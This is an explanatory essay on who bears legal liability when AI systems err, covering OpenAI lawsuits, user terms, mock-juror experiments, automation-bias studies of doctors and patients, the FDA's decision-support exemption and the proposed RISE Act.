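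An innocent victim needs compensation, but not necessarily all of it from OpenAI. Ms Dela Torre decided to dismiss her lawyers, file the papers and carry on after the ruling. In principle, Nippon could ask the court to make her pay. But many people could not pay a $300,000 bill, and the threat of one may not deter someone with little to lose. OpenAI is then the only other party that could have reduced the risk and could also pay for the harm. This argument supports giving OpenAI a share of the loss if it was careless, but doesn't show that it was.

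### Terms of use that tell everyone to check

OpenAI's terms also place the burden of checking on users. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 sets of terms and related policies from nine providers of AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. Two researchers sorted the clauses by subject, including who owns the output and who is responsible for errors. They found the same basic arrangement throughout, in which users generally get the rights to the output along with responsibility for its accuracy and legality.

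Under OpenAI's terms, users "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness for your use case" and have a human review it where appropriate. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, provides its service at the user's "own risk" and limits its total liability to $100 or the amount the user has paid, whichever is greater. Replit and JetBrains, which sell programming tools, go further and require users to cover certain losses or legal claims that arise from their use.

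Treude's study is about software development, so it can't show what specialised medical or legal services require. But several of the documents, including OpenAI's terms and Anthropic's consumer terms, also cover general chatbots that lay people use.

As in the earlier hypothetical figures, the same clause requires the most work from the users least able to do it. A doctor can check an answer about chest pain using what she already knows, but a lay user must pay a professional or rely on his own judgement, which may be no better than the chatbot's.

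OpenAI also gives its enterprise customers a protection that ordinary users lack. It promises to cover some claims arising from output they use, unless they ignored or switched off relevant safety or citation features. This is sensible because the customer has a specific task it can do, and the company takes on some of the remaining risk. OpenAI could make a similar promise to consumers. The tenant would then have done the checking required of her if she had opened the court record that ChatGPT linked to, even if the system had still misled her about whether the case existed.

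Treude also notes that these obligations rarely appear in the product, and many software developers may see the terms only when they open an account. A person who agreed two years ago to evaluate output is unlikely to remember doing so when she asks about a pain in her leg.

### How far the law enforces these terms

Consumer law limits the effect of such clauses. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business cannot exclude or restrict its liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. Agreeing to such an exclusion does not by itself mean that a consumer has accepted the risk. Other terms must be fair, so a court could refuse to enforce one that put the consumer at too great a disadvantage. A $100 limit would therefore give a chatbot company no protection if an English court found that its negligence had injured a patient.

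California courts enforce only some releases from liability. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the state's Supreme Court refused to enforce a hospital's release from liability for negligence because patients needed treatment and had no real bargaining power. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot is not an essential service like a hospital. But in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), the same court held that even a release for recreational activities generally cannot cover gross negligence, an extreme failure to take care.

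A clause that requires users to evaluate output doesn't exclude liability, but OpenAI could use it as evidence that the pastor knew he should consult a doctor, and ask the jury to reduce his damages. A reduction seems fair if he ignored a clear warning about his symptoms, but much less fair if the only warning was in terms he had never read and ChatGPT was telling him to wait.

The clause gives OpenAI even less protection against Nippon, which was not using ChatGPT and had not agreed to the clause. Ms Dela Torre's promise to OpenAI can't take away another company's right to sue. The clause may still help OpenAI argue that it took some precautions.

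Nippon says that OpenAI went further on 29 October 2025 and prohibited people from using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. This was nine months after Ms Dela Torre's first motion, and Nippon takes it as a sign that OpenAI had known about the risk. That inference is weak by itself, because companies should be able to improve their rules without admitting that the old ones were careless. But a ban in the terms is also a weak precaution if ChatGPT keeps answering the prohibited questions, and it leaves users with the blame for a use that the company could prevent.

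### Marketing that invites trust

Nippon's complaint mentions that ChatGPT scored 297 on the Uniform Bar Examination, which many American states use to license lawyers. *Designed to Cross* says that advertising about the exam invited people to rely on ChatGPT and contributed to Ms Dela Torre's trust in it. The complaint doesn't allege this, and says only that she described ChatGPT in a court filing as a tool "specifically designed to help individuals like [her]", without saying where she got that idea.

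Exam results could nevertheless mislead lay people more than experts. A lawyer knows that passing the bar exam doesn't make someone competent to run a lawsuit, and that an exam question supplies the relevant facts, whereas a client may leave out the document that decides her case. A lay user may reasonably take "passed the bar exam" to mean "can do what my lawyer does". A company that uses the result to attract such users has less reason to complain when they believe it.

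The closest American precedent is the Federal Trade Commission's case against DoNotPay, which advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC, which enforces federal consumer protection law, alleged that the company had not tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The FTC's order, finalised in February 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers, and stop claiming that its service performed like a real lawyer unless it had evidence.

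DoNotPay settled, so no court decided whether its advertising was unlawful. It also claimed much more than an exam score would, presenting its service as a replacement for a lawyer. A company that accurately reports an exam result and explains what the exam leaves out is in a better position. The order is still useful because it requires the company to check a claim before making it. A subscriber has no practical way to test a "robot lawyer" against a human one, but the company can compare their work on hundreds of questions.

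In a private lawsuit, Ms Dela Torre might have to prove that she saw an advertisement and relied on it. A regulator such as the FTC can stop a misleading claim without working out how much each user believed it, which helps lay people who would never discover that the advertising was wrong.

### How mock jurors divided the fault

A jury in a case like these might have to divide the fault among the user, the company and the victim. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* tested how people do this by having 199 American adults, recruited online, each judge two of four invented cases. In every case, someone used an AI system and another person lost $100,000. The company being sued had both built and deployed the system, so it was a developer in the sense used here.

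In the first stage, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the developer and the AI system itself. They then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. In the last stage, they saw how different legal rules would turn their percentages into money.

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both cases, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one of them, for a total of 97 judgments. In 71 of those judgments, at least part of the system's share went to the user or the victim rather than to the company that built it.

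One participant acting as a juror first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the developer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. After removing the AI system from the list of those to blame, the participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the developer and 45% to the user. The developer's share fell, whereas it would have risen to 55% if the developer had absorbed the system's share.

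The figure of 71 makes the effect look larger than it may be. A juror who removes the AI system and scales up everyone else's share in proportion will also move some of the fault to the user and victim. After allowing for this, the experiment still found an extra shift towards them in 26 of 95 judgments, or 27%. (Two participants had blamed the AI system for everything, so there were no other shares to scale up.)

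In one of the four cases, a man asked a friend how to lose weight, and the friend passed on a diet plan from an AI system, including its warning that people with kidney problems should see a doctor. The friend also suggested a weekly fast. The man had a kidney condition, ignored the warning and was hospitalized. In the second stage, participants put an average of 64% of the fault on him. This suggests that a clear warning about a known condition can count heavily against a patient. The result has little bearing on *Winters*, because the diet plan in the experiment was safe and the friend's own advice caused the injury.

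The experiment also did not test whether expertise changes the result. One of the users was an editor and another had no technical skill, but their cases differed in many other ways. To measure the effect of expertise, participants would need to judge the same wrong answer and the same injury, with a doctor as the user in one version and a lay person in the other. All the participants had university degrees, and they decided without hearing lawyers or discussing the case with other jurors. The experiment covered accidents, while Nippon accuses OpenAI of deliberate interference.

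The paper recommends making careless developers and users jointly liable, so that a victim could collect the full award from either. For example, a victim who loses $100,000 might be 10% at fault, the developer 20%, and the user, who has no money, 70%. If each defendant owes only its own share, the victim normally gets $20,000. Under joint liability, the developer would have to pay $90,000 and could try to recover the user's share later. In an experiment, few participants who learned about rules like this changed their findings enough to alter who had to pay. This is reassuring, though an experiment of this size could easily miss a modest effect.

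Joint liability would protect victims when a lay user cannot pay, and it would give developers a reason to prevent mistakes that such users cannot catch. But it could also make a developer that was only slightly careless pay for a user's much worse conduct. It also would not help when jurors shift the AI system's share of the fault to the victim, as they did in 40 of the 97 judgments. In a case like the pastor's, the user is also the victim, so any fault that jurors shifted from ChatGPT to him would reduce his damages.

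## Doctors and patients as checkers of medical AI

The argument for asking more of expert users assumes that they catch AI errors that lay users miss. Medicine is a good place to test this, because researchers can deliberately show people wrong answers and count how many they accept. The experiments only partly support the assumption. Training helps doctors catch errors, but they still accept many wrong answers, and when the AI system is better than they are, they also reject correct ones.

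Much of this research concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence or one's own judgement contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on how doctors reason.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. The radiologists believed a new AI system was suggesting a grade for each scan, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

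In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 20 radiology trainees. GPT-4 Turbo, a model from the 2023–24 generation, wrote text reports of 15 fictional breast cases, and two radiologists corrected them. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk. For each case, half the trainees saw an accurate estimate and the other half saw one that was off by at least 33 percentage points.

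The table gives the share of correct answers in each experiment. For the trainees, a correct answer was the right next step, such as a biopsy.

| Readers | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch: 11 inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch: 11 moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch: 5 very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
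| Dusunceli Atman: 10 early-stage trainees | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman: 10 advanced trainees | 90.7% | 89.3% |

When the AI's suggestion was right, experience made almost no difference to how accurately the radiologists graded mammograms. When it was wrong, the most experienced group chose the right grade more than twice as often as the least experienced, but was still wrong more than half the time. The most experienced group averaged more than 15 years' experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

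Surprisingly, trainees with four or five years' experience resisted wrong advice better than these veterans, probably because the trainees read a written description of each scan, so someone had already found the abnormality for them. The groups are also very small. The early-stage trainees somewhat doubted the wrong estimates, giving them a median confidence rating of 3 out of 5, but often followed them anyway. In cancer cases, a misleading estimate reduced their accuracy on the next step from 92% to 48%.

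False alarms have a similar effect. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which labelled a harmless blood vessel as a possible aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called the scan clear in 19 of 30 readings without the false markings, but in only 7 with them. Very experienced readers called it clear in 19 of 30 both times.

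Keeping AI away from junior doctors would prevent these errors, but *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) points out that they also gain the most from correct advice. In *Wilsher*, the junior doctor met his duty by asking a senior colleague to check, and that approach fits this evidence better. Ideally, the senior colleague would read the scan before seeing the AI's suggestion, because AI suggestions also misled the experienced doctors in Dratsch's study.

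Dratsch told RSNA that making people feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias. If so, a legal duty to check would itself help reduce that bias, though his experiment didn't test this.

### Doctors and language models

A language model can give reasons for a wrong answer, which may make the error harder to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians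 Wrong*.

The doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Since only half the cases contained an error, the flawed recommendations probably lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. All the doctors in the trial had taken the course, so its effect can't be measured. It may have helped, but it clearly didn't make them reliable checkers.

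*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested a system built on GPT-4o that listens to a consultation and suggests diagnoses. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. They included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the system and 62.3% without it.

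The system's errors were its own, not planted by the researchers. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who couldn't see it gave that diagnosis 38.8% of the time, because the cases were hard. The 17-point difference is therefore a better measure of the harm than the 55.8%, though with so few doctors it could be chance. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the system, which is a reason to want an independent replication.

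### Citations that mislead

Earlier sections recommended linking each AI-cited case to the court's record. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested the medical equivalent. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines and textbooks on skin disease and cites the passages its answer draws on. CORA used Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model from 2025.

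Forty-six doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

When doctors had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions if no passage seemed to support CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The doctors who abandoned a correct answer had made the same check a careful lawyer would make, and it misled them. Chanda and colleagues warn that these numbers are small and that they didn't vary the citations at random.

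A medical citation has to point to the evidence that makes the answer correct. A genuine passage about the right disease may not contain that evidence, and even specialists had trouble telling when it didn't. Showing the model's reasoning may not help either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), misleading answers often failed to improve doctors' own answers or made them worse, and showing the reasoning did not reduce this effect.

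### Errors that training cannot reveal

Some errors don't conflict with anything a doctor knows. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) invented a disease and a drug, then asked doctors to treat 60 fictional patients. The doctors believed an AI system had labelled each patient as highly or only slightly sensitive to the drug. The labels were in fact meaningless, because 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The doctors saw the outcome after each decision, so they had enough information to discover this.

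Few of the 105 doctors in the analysis noticed that the drug worked equally well for patients labelled highly sensitive and for the others. They gave it to 89% of the first group and 56% of the second. They rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer was 50 for both. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the doctors failed to notice that too. Vinas and colleagues had earlier given a similar task to anonymous internet users, who made the same mistake.

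The doctors couldn't use medical knowledge to spot the false labels, because nobody had heard of the disease. They could find the error only by comparing results across many patients, and they had made this harder by treating fewer patients in one group. Real AI systems can fail in a similar way, for example by working poorly for a group of patients who were rare in the training data. A doctor who sees one such patient a month would need years to notice, but a hospital or developer can compare thousands of outcomes, so it makes sense to give that check to them.

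### Patients and chatbots

Lay users have a different problem. In an Oxford trial, Bean and colleagues gave members of the public written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some participants used one of three 2024 models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports on a study with 1,298 participants. The models identified a correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios when researchers tested them alone, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group.

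This gap arose mostly because users often left out important details and didn't always recognise the right condition when a model mentioned it, not because they believed false statements. *LLMs for Medical Consultation* calls the difference between a model's performance on a complete written case and on a patient's own account the "preformulation gap". A doctor closes it by asking questions. A patient with chest pain may not know that a recent long flight matters, so she doesn't mention it, and she can't learn from checking the answer that her question was incomplete. The developer can reduce the problem by having the system ask about such details before it gives advice.

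Researchers have since tested newer systems, though without members of the public using them. Ramaswamy and colleagues evaluated ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, and found that in more than half of emergencies it told the patient to seek care within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice usually became less urgent if family or friends had played down the symptoms. *LLMs for Medical Consultation* cites both results. These results make the Florida pastor's account in *Winters* more plausible, but they cannot show what ChatGPT told him.

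*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) repeated part of this evaluation with 17 new scenarios and five leading models, adding GPT-5.3 Instant later. The models scored an average of 63.6% in one format and 70.1% in another, so some of the reported failures may reflect how researchers asked the questions. Newer models may well have narrowed the gap that Bean and colleagues found, but confirming this would take another trial with ordinary users.

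Other studies asked lay people to judge finished answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors and ten lay people rated replies from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions of the kind patients ask. The doctors clearly distinguished better replies from worse ones, while the lay people rated them all about equally. Lay readers even found ChatGPT's replies harder to understand when doctors considered them more accurate and complete. Ten people are too few to be conclusive, but a larger study of an older model, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), had similar results. Lay readers who didn't know where an answer came from rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers, and were willing to act on them. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of chatbots that speak their answers aloud, attributes lay users' difficulty in judging answers to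 their lack of training in comparing possible diagnoses.

### When overriding the AI does harm

So far the wrong answers have come from the AI, but a doctor who disagrees with it can also be wrong, and this becomes more common as AI improves.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% on written cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The doctors with access therefore gained almost nothing from a tool that diagnosed better than they did. But in a later trial with 92 doctors, GPT-4 improved their decisions about testing and treatment, NEJM Clinician reports.

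More recent models have larger leads. Medical Economics describes a test in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty hospital doctors scored 15.9% on 302 of those cases. In another test, a system from Microsoft was right about four times as often as doctors on 56 difficult cases, but the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Both tests used unusually hard cases, so they are weak evidence about routine appointments.

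The last two rows of this table, calculated from Chanda and colleagues' counts, show what would have happened if the doctors had treated CORA's advice differently.

| How the final answer is chosen | Correct out of 736 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Doctor after reading CORA's answer and citations | 608 | 82.6% |
| CORA's answer every time | 644 | 87.5% |
| The right one, whenever either the doctor or CORA was right | 692 | 94.0% |

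A perfect check would have added 48 correct answers to the total CORA achieved alone, but the doctors' checking lowered that total by 36. Although they corrected some of CORA's mistakes, they more often kept their own wrong answers.

Even a missing citation was a poor reason to reject CORA's answer. In 75 decisions, the doctor saw no passage supporting CORA's answer, and either the doctor or CORA was right, but not both. CORA was right in 50 of these and the doctors' final answers were correct in 40, so the doctors would have done better by accepting CORA's answer in all 75.

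This doesn't mean that doctors should stop checking. The study used only multiple-choice questions for which CORA had rated its own search results sufficient, and all the relevant facts were on the page. In a clinic, a doctor can examine the patient and may know things that nobody typed into the system.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) found similar results using photographs instead of written questions and an image classifier instead of a language model. Clinicians initially disagreed with the AI in 499 assessments. They accepted its diagnosis in 395 of these and were right 95.9% of the time. When they rejected it, they were right only 31.7% of the time. Professors rejected the AI more often than trainees did and were right in 11 of 26 rejections, while junior trainees were right in 8 of 48.

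The professors therefore had better reason than the juniors to judge independently of the AI, but they still lost more correct answers than they saved by doing so. A rule that experts should simply trust their own judgement would have made these patients worse off.

Doctors and AI systems can nevertheless do better together than either does alone, because they tend to make different mistakes. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) cites a Max Planck study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining people and AI were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI. Those results came from pooling independent opinions, and a doctor's opinion is no longer independent if she reads the AI's answer first and then decides whether she agrees.

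A sensible duty to check would therefore direct doctors to the facts the system may lack. The doctor should ask whether the system was given the patient's other illnesses, whether the examination contradicts its answer, and whether anyone has tested it on patients like this one. If she still disagrees with it, she can often order another test or ask a colleague. That costs more than simply choosing between her answer and the system's, but by the cost formula used earlier, it is usually worth it when the stakes are high.

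### The FDA's test of independent review

American law already uses the expert's ability to check as a dividing line. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals is not a medical device, so its maker can sell it without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images, or signals from instruments such as heart monitors
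- it works with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines
- it supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she need not rely primarily on them

The FDA explains these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. To meet the last one, the maker should describe in plain language what the software is for, what information it uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it has performed. The guidance is not binding, but it indicates when the FDA is likely to act. The 2026 version is more lenient than the 2022 version. For example, the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and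 the software meets the other conditions.

A system that reads mammograms is a device no matter how well it explains itself, because it analyses images. A system like CORA, which works from text and shows its sources, looks much more like the software Congress meant to exempt. If it qualifies, the FDA doesn't examine it before doctors use it, so doctors bear more of the burden of catching its errors. The learned intermediary rule relies on professionals in a similar way.

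The FDA's condition depends on whether a doctor can review the basis for a recommendation, and CORA lets her do that. But Chanda and colleagues found that in 15 of 23 decisions, doctors who thought the basis supported a wrong answer abandoned a right one. A better condition would also require the maker to show that doctors who review the basis make fewer mistakes, including when the software is wrong. The maker could test this by planting errors, as Dratsch did.

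The exemption does not cover software for patients. Software intended to tell patients or their carers what illness the patient has or how to treat it can be a device even if it explains every step. That fits the Oxford trial, since an explanation is of little use to someone who can't evaluate it. But the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules against many low-risk apps. Device status also depends on intended use, so the developer of a general chatbot can argue that it never meant the chatbot to diagnose anyone. But the FDA can look beyond a disclaimer to how a company designs and advertises its product.

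### Jurors and the radiologist who disagreed

A doctor deciding whether to override an AI system may also consider how the decision would look in court. In a 2025 experiment, Bernstein and colleagues had roughly 1,300 American adults imagine they were jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Some read that the radiologist had worked without AI, others that an AI system had also missed the problem, and others that the AI had found it but the radiologist had disagreed.

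In the brain bleed case, about 56% of jurors sided with the patient when there was no AI, and about 73% did when the AI had found the bleed. When the AI had missed it too, about 50% did, which was not clearly different from the result without AI. The cancer case followed the same pattern. The radiologist had made the same mistake every time, but jurors judged it more harshly if she had overruled an AI that was right.

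This gives doctors a reason to defer even when they have good grounds not to. Berz illustrates how often an alarm can be false. Suppose 1% of women who attend screening have cancer, and a test detects 90% of cancers but also raises an alarm for 9% of healthy women. Out of 10,000 women, the test will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 891. A radiologist who dismissed an alarm with no other information would be right about ten times in eleven, but jurors only hear about a case where she dismissed the alarm and the patient had cancer.

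Telling jurors the system's error rate helps somewhat. When Bernstein and colleagues told jurors how often the AI's alarms were false, support for the patient in the brain bleed case fell from about 73% to about 49%. The effect was smaller in the cancer case and could have been due to chance. A court should let both sides present this evidence, because a low rate of false alarms would make ignoring an alarm harder to defend.

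The participants read short descriptions on their own, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. Their answers are also less relevant in England, where judges decide medical negligence claims without a jury. But doctors and insurers who expect jurors to react this way may change how they work before any case reaches court. The easiest way for doctors to protect themselves from this kind of blame is to order another scan whenever the AI raises an alarm, and with 891 false alarms for every 90 real ones, that could mean many unnecessary scans.

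### The hospital's share and the doctor's

Berz argues that English negligence law should not leave individual doctors to decide whether an AI system deserves trust. Doctors can't inspect the system's training data, and a system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular one. Berz would shift part of the burden of justifying the system's use to those who design, approve and endorse it. The article covers diagnostic systems that find patterns in medical data, not chatbots, but doctors are no better able to see how a language model works.

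Under this proposal, better average accuracy would not by itself oblige a doctor to use an AI system or to follow its advice. Several conditions would have to hold:

- the system has regulatory approval
- a body such as NICE, which issues guidance to the National Health Service, endorses it
- it suits the patient
- the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation

Once these conditions hold, a doctor should normally use the system and engage with its advice. She needs a reason beyond general unease to depart from that advice, such as evidence that the system performs poorly for patients like hers.

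The same conditions protect a doctor who follows bad advice, because relying on an endorsed system within its intended scope would normally be reasonable under *Bolam*. She could still be negligent if she ignored a warning in the instructions, or relied on a result that the patient's symptoms or other tests contradicted. Berz thinks she may have to investigate further when a mistake could be fatal and the system gives no intelligible reason for its advice.

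Berz also addresses the difficulty patients face in proving what went wrong inside a system they cannot see. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), the Court of Appeal held that an employer's failure to measure noise levels on its ships should count against it when a worker sued over his hearing loss. Berz would extend this principle to a hospital that should have recorded an AI system's output and the doctor's response but didn't. Such records would also help a careful doctor prove that she checked the output.

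One could reply that the doctor is the last safeguard. She meets the patient after everyone else in the chain has finished, and may be the only person who can tell that a recommendation makes no sense for him. If she can point to NICE or the hospital, she may stop checking. European Union law also relies on human oversight of high-risk systems. Berz accepts much of this argument and would keep the doctor legally accountable for the final decision.

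The experiments above show that being the last to check does not make a doctor good at catching errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital's AI system reads 20,000 scans a year and makes a serious error on 400 of them. If doctors catch half, the other 200 errors reach patients. If the hospital fixes a fault that causes a quarter of the errors, only 150 get through. Without the fix, doctors would have to catch 62.5% of the errors instead of 50% to get the same result, and keep doing so every year. In Dratsch's study, the most experienced radiologists gave the correct grade in only 45.5% of the cases with wrong suggestions, even though they knew they were taking part in a study.

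The doctor's duty to check the AI is still worth keeping, because without it all 400 errors would reach patients. But the hospital needs to find out how well she can perform it. It could add a few old scans with known diagnoses to the daily workload, attach deliberately wrong AI suggestions to them, and correct each suggestion before it affected anyone's care. The results would show which kinds of error its doctors usually miss, and therefore which scans need a second reader who hasn't seen the AI's answer.

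## The RISE Act and immunity for AI used by licensed professionals

The FDA exempts some software from official review because a doctor can review its advice herself. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, would use similar reasoning to shield developers from lawsuits. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the bill as S. 2081 on 12 June 2025. Under the bill, a developer that publishes enough about its AI system would be immune from civil liability for the system's mistakes when a licensed professional uses it for a client. Ordinary liability law would apply if a lay user got the same wrong answer.

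The bill is not law. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, and PolicySoup's tracking page, *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), showed no further activity as of July 2026. The bill will lapse if it is not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Its proposed start date, 1 December 2025, has already passed.

### Who counts as a professional

The bill covers use by a "learned professional", a person who meets all four of these conditions:

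- she has specialised education, training, knowledge or skill in a profession
- she has a licence, certificate or other authorisation from a federal or state authority to practise it
- she must follow professional standards and owes her clients a duty of care
- she exercises independent professional judgement when using tools, including AI

*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from Senator Cynthia Lummis's office, gives doctors, lawyers, engineers and financial advisers as examples of the professionals the definition covers. The definition requires a licence, however skilled the person is, so it would exclude most software engineers. That makes the rule easy to apply, but a licence is a rough guide to whether someone can check a particular answer. For example, a dermatologist has the same medical licence as a cardiologist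 but may be less able to check an answer about a heart drug.

Under the fourth condition, if a doctor copies a dose from an AI system without thinking, her patient could argue that she exercised no independent judgement, so she was not a learned professional and the developer has no immunity. The developer would then, oddly, have more protection when the doctor was careful than when she was careless. A court might avoid this by treating the condition as a description of her job, regardless of how she acted in that case.

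### What counts as an error

An error includes any false, misleading, fabricated or incomplete output that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm". It also includes a failure to do something the product is presented, even implicitly, as able to do. Since someone suing for negligence must normally prove that the harm was foreseeable, the immunity covers the mistakes for which a developer is most likely to be liable.

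The immunity also covers claims by people other than the client. If a lawyer's brief cites an invented case, an opponent who paid for a search for that case could not sue the developer. A lawyer who compensated her own client probably couldn't recover any of that money from the developer either.

### What the developer must publish

Before releasing the system, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification, and keep both current. The model card describes the system's training data sources, testing methods, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the system's behaviour, including any hidden prompt, any document that guided its training, and the guidance given to people who rated its answers. The developer may redact trade secrets only if they are unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction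 in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the system's known limitations, failure modes and suitable uses.

A model card has to be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", so a vague card may qualify if every company publishes vague ones.

The developer has 30 days to update these documents after it releases a new version or discovers a new and material failure mode. If it misses the deadline, it loses its immunity only if the missed update causes harm after the deadline. This is more lenient than the rule VentureBeat (2025) reported, under which missing the deadline is enough to lose immunity. Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that its system confuses two drugs, and publishes nothing. The clause does not help a patient injured on 20 March. It helps one injured on 10 April only if she can show that an update would have prevented the injury, which will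 be difficult if her doctor never reads model cards.

The 30-day clause also has a drafting problem. It refers to documentation "as described in subsection (a)(1)", but the documentation for professionals is described in subsection (a)(2). A developer could argue that it never had to update the document a doctor is most likely to read.

The immunity does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. Where it applies, it overrides state-law claims, except those based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or conduct outside professional use. PYMNTS contrasts this with a moratorium on state AI laws that Congress was then considering, which would also have stopped states from regulating how companies design AI.

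### One wrong dose, four users

Suppose an AI system recommends ten times the right dose of a blood thinner, and the person who takes it has a serious bleed. The developer published everything the bill requires and was not reckless.

| Who asked the AI system | Would the developer be immune? | Whom the injured person could sue |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor treating a patient | Yes, unless her lack of judgement disqualifies her | The doctor, and usually her employer |
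| Nurse treating a patient | Probably | The nurse, and usually her employer |
| Off-duty doctor advising a neighbour | Probably not | The doctor and the developer |
| Patient at home | No | The developer |

The patient would have to prove that the doctor was careless. A tenfold overdose of a common drug should be easy to notice, so he would probably succeed. If a competent doctor would have missed the error, his claim against her would fail, and the bill would bar his claim against the developer.

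The hospital's position is uncertain because the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who modifies an AI product, controls its intended uses or makes it available under their own brand. A hospital that adapts a dosing tool and puts its own name on it could therefore claim the immunity too. The bill does not make clear whether the immunity would cover only claims about the wrong output or also a claim that the hospital should have tested the tool before giving it to staff.

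A registered nurse has a licence and owes her patients a duty of care, so she probably qualifies as a professional under the Act. But if she was carrying out a doctor's instructions, the developer's immunity could depend on whether she was exercising independent judgement. The Act also requires a "client" to engage the professional's services and rely on her advice. A patient who arrives unconscious has done neither, at least not personally. Congress could fix this by defining "client" to include anyone a professional treats in the course of her work.

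The off-duty doctor can spot the overdose as well as she could at work. But a neighbour who casually asks her a question is probably not a client, so he could sue the developer although her patients could not. If he asked because she was a doctor and she agreed to look after him, a court might decide that he had become her patient. If she took the dose herself, there would be no client and so no immunity, although her training would be a strong reason to reduce her damages.

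The patient at home could sue the developer, but the bill would not make it easier for him to win. He would still have to prove negligence or a defective product, and a court might reduce his damages if he ignored an obvious warning. If he got the dose from a chatbot on his doctor's website, the developer would probably have no immunity, because he, not the doctor, was using it. The developer could argue that the doctor was using the chatbot to provide her services, and the bill's text doesn't rule out that reading.

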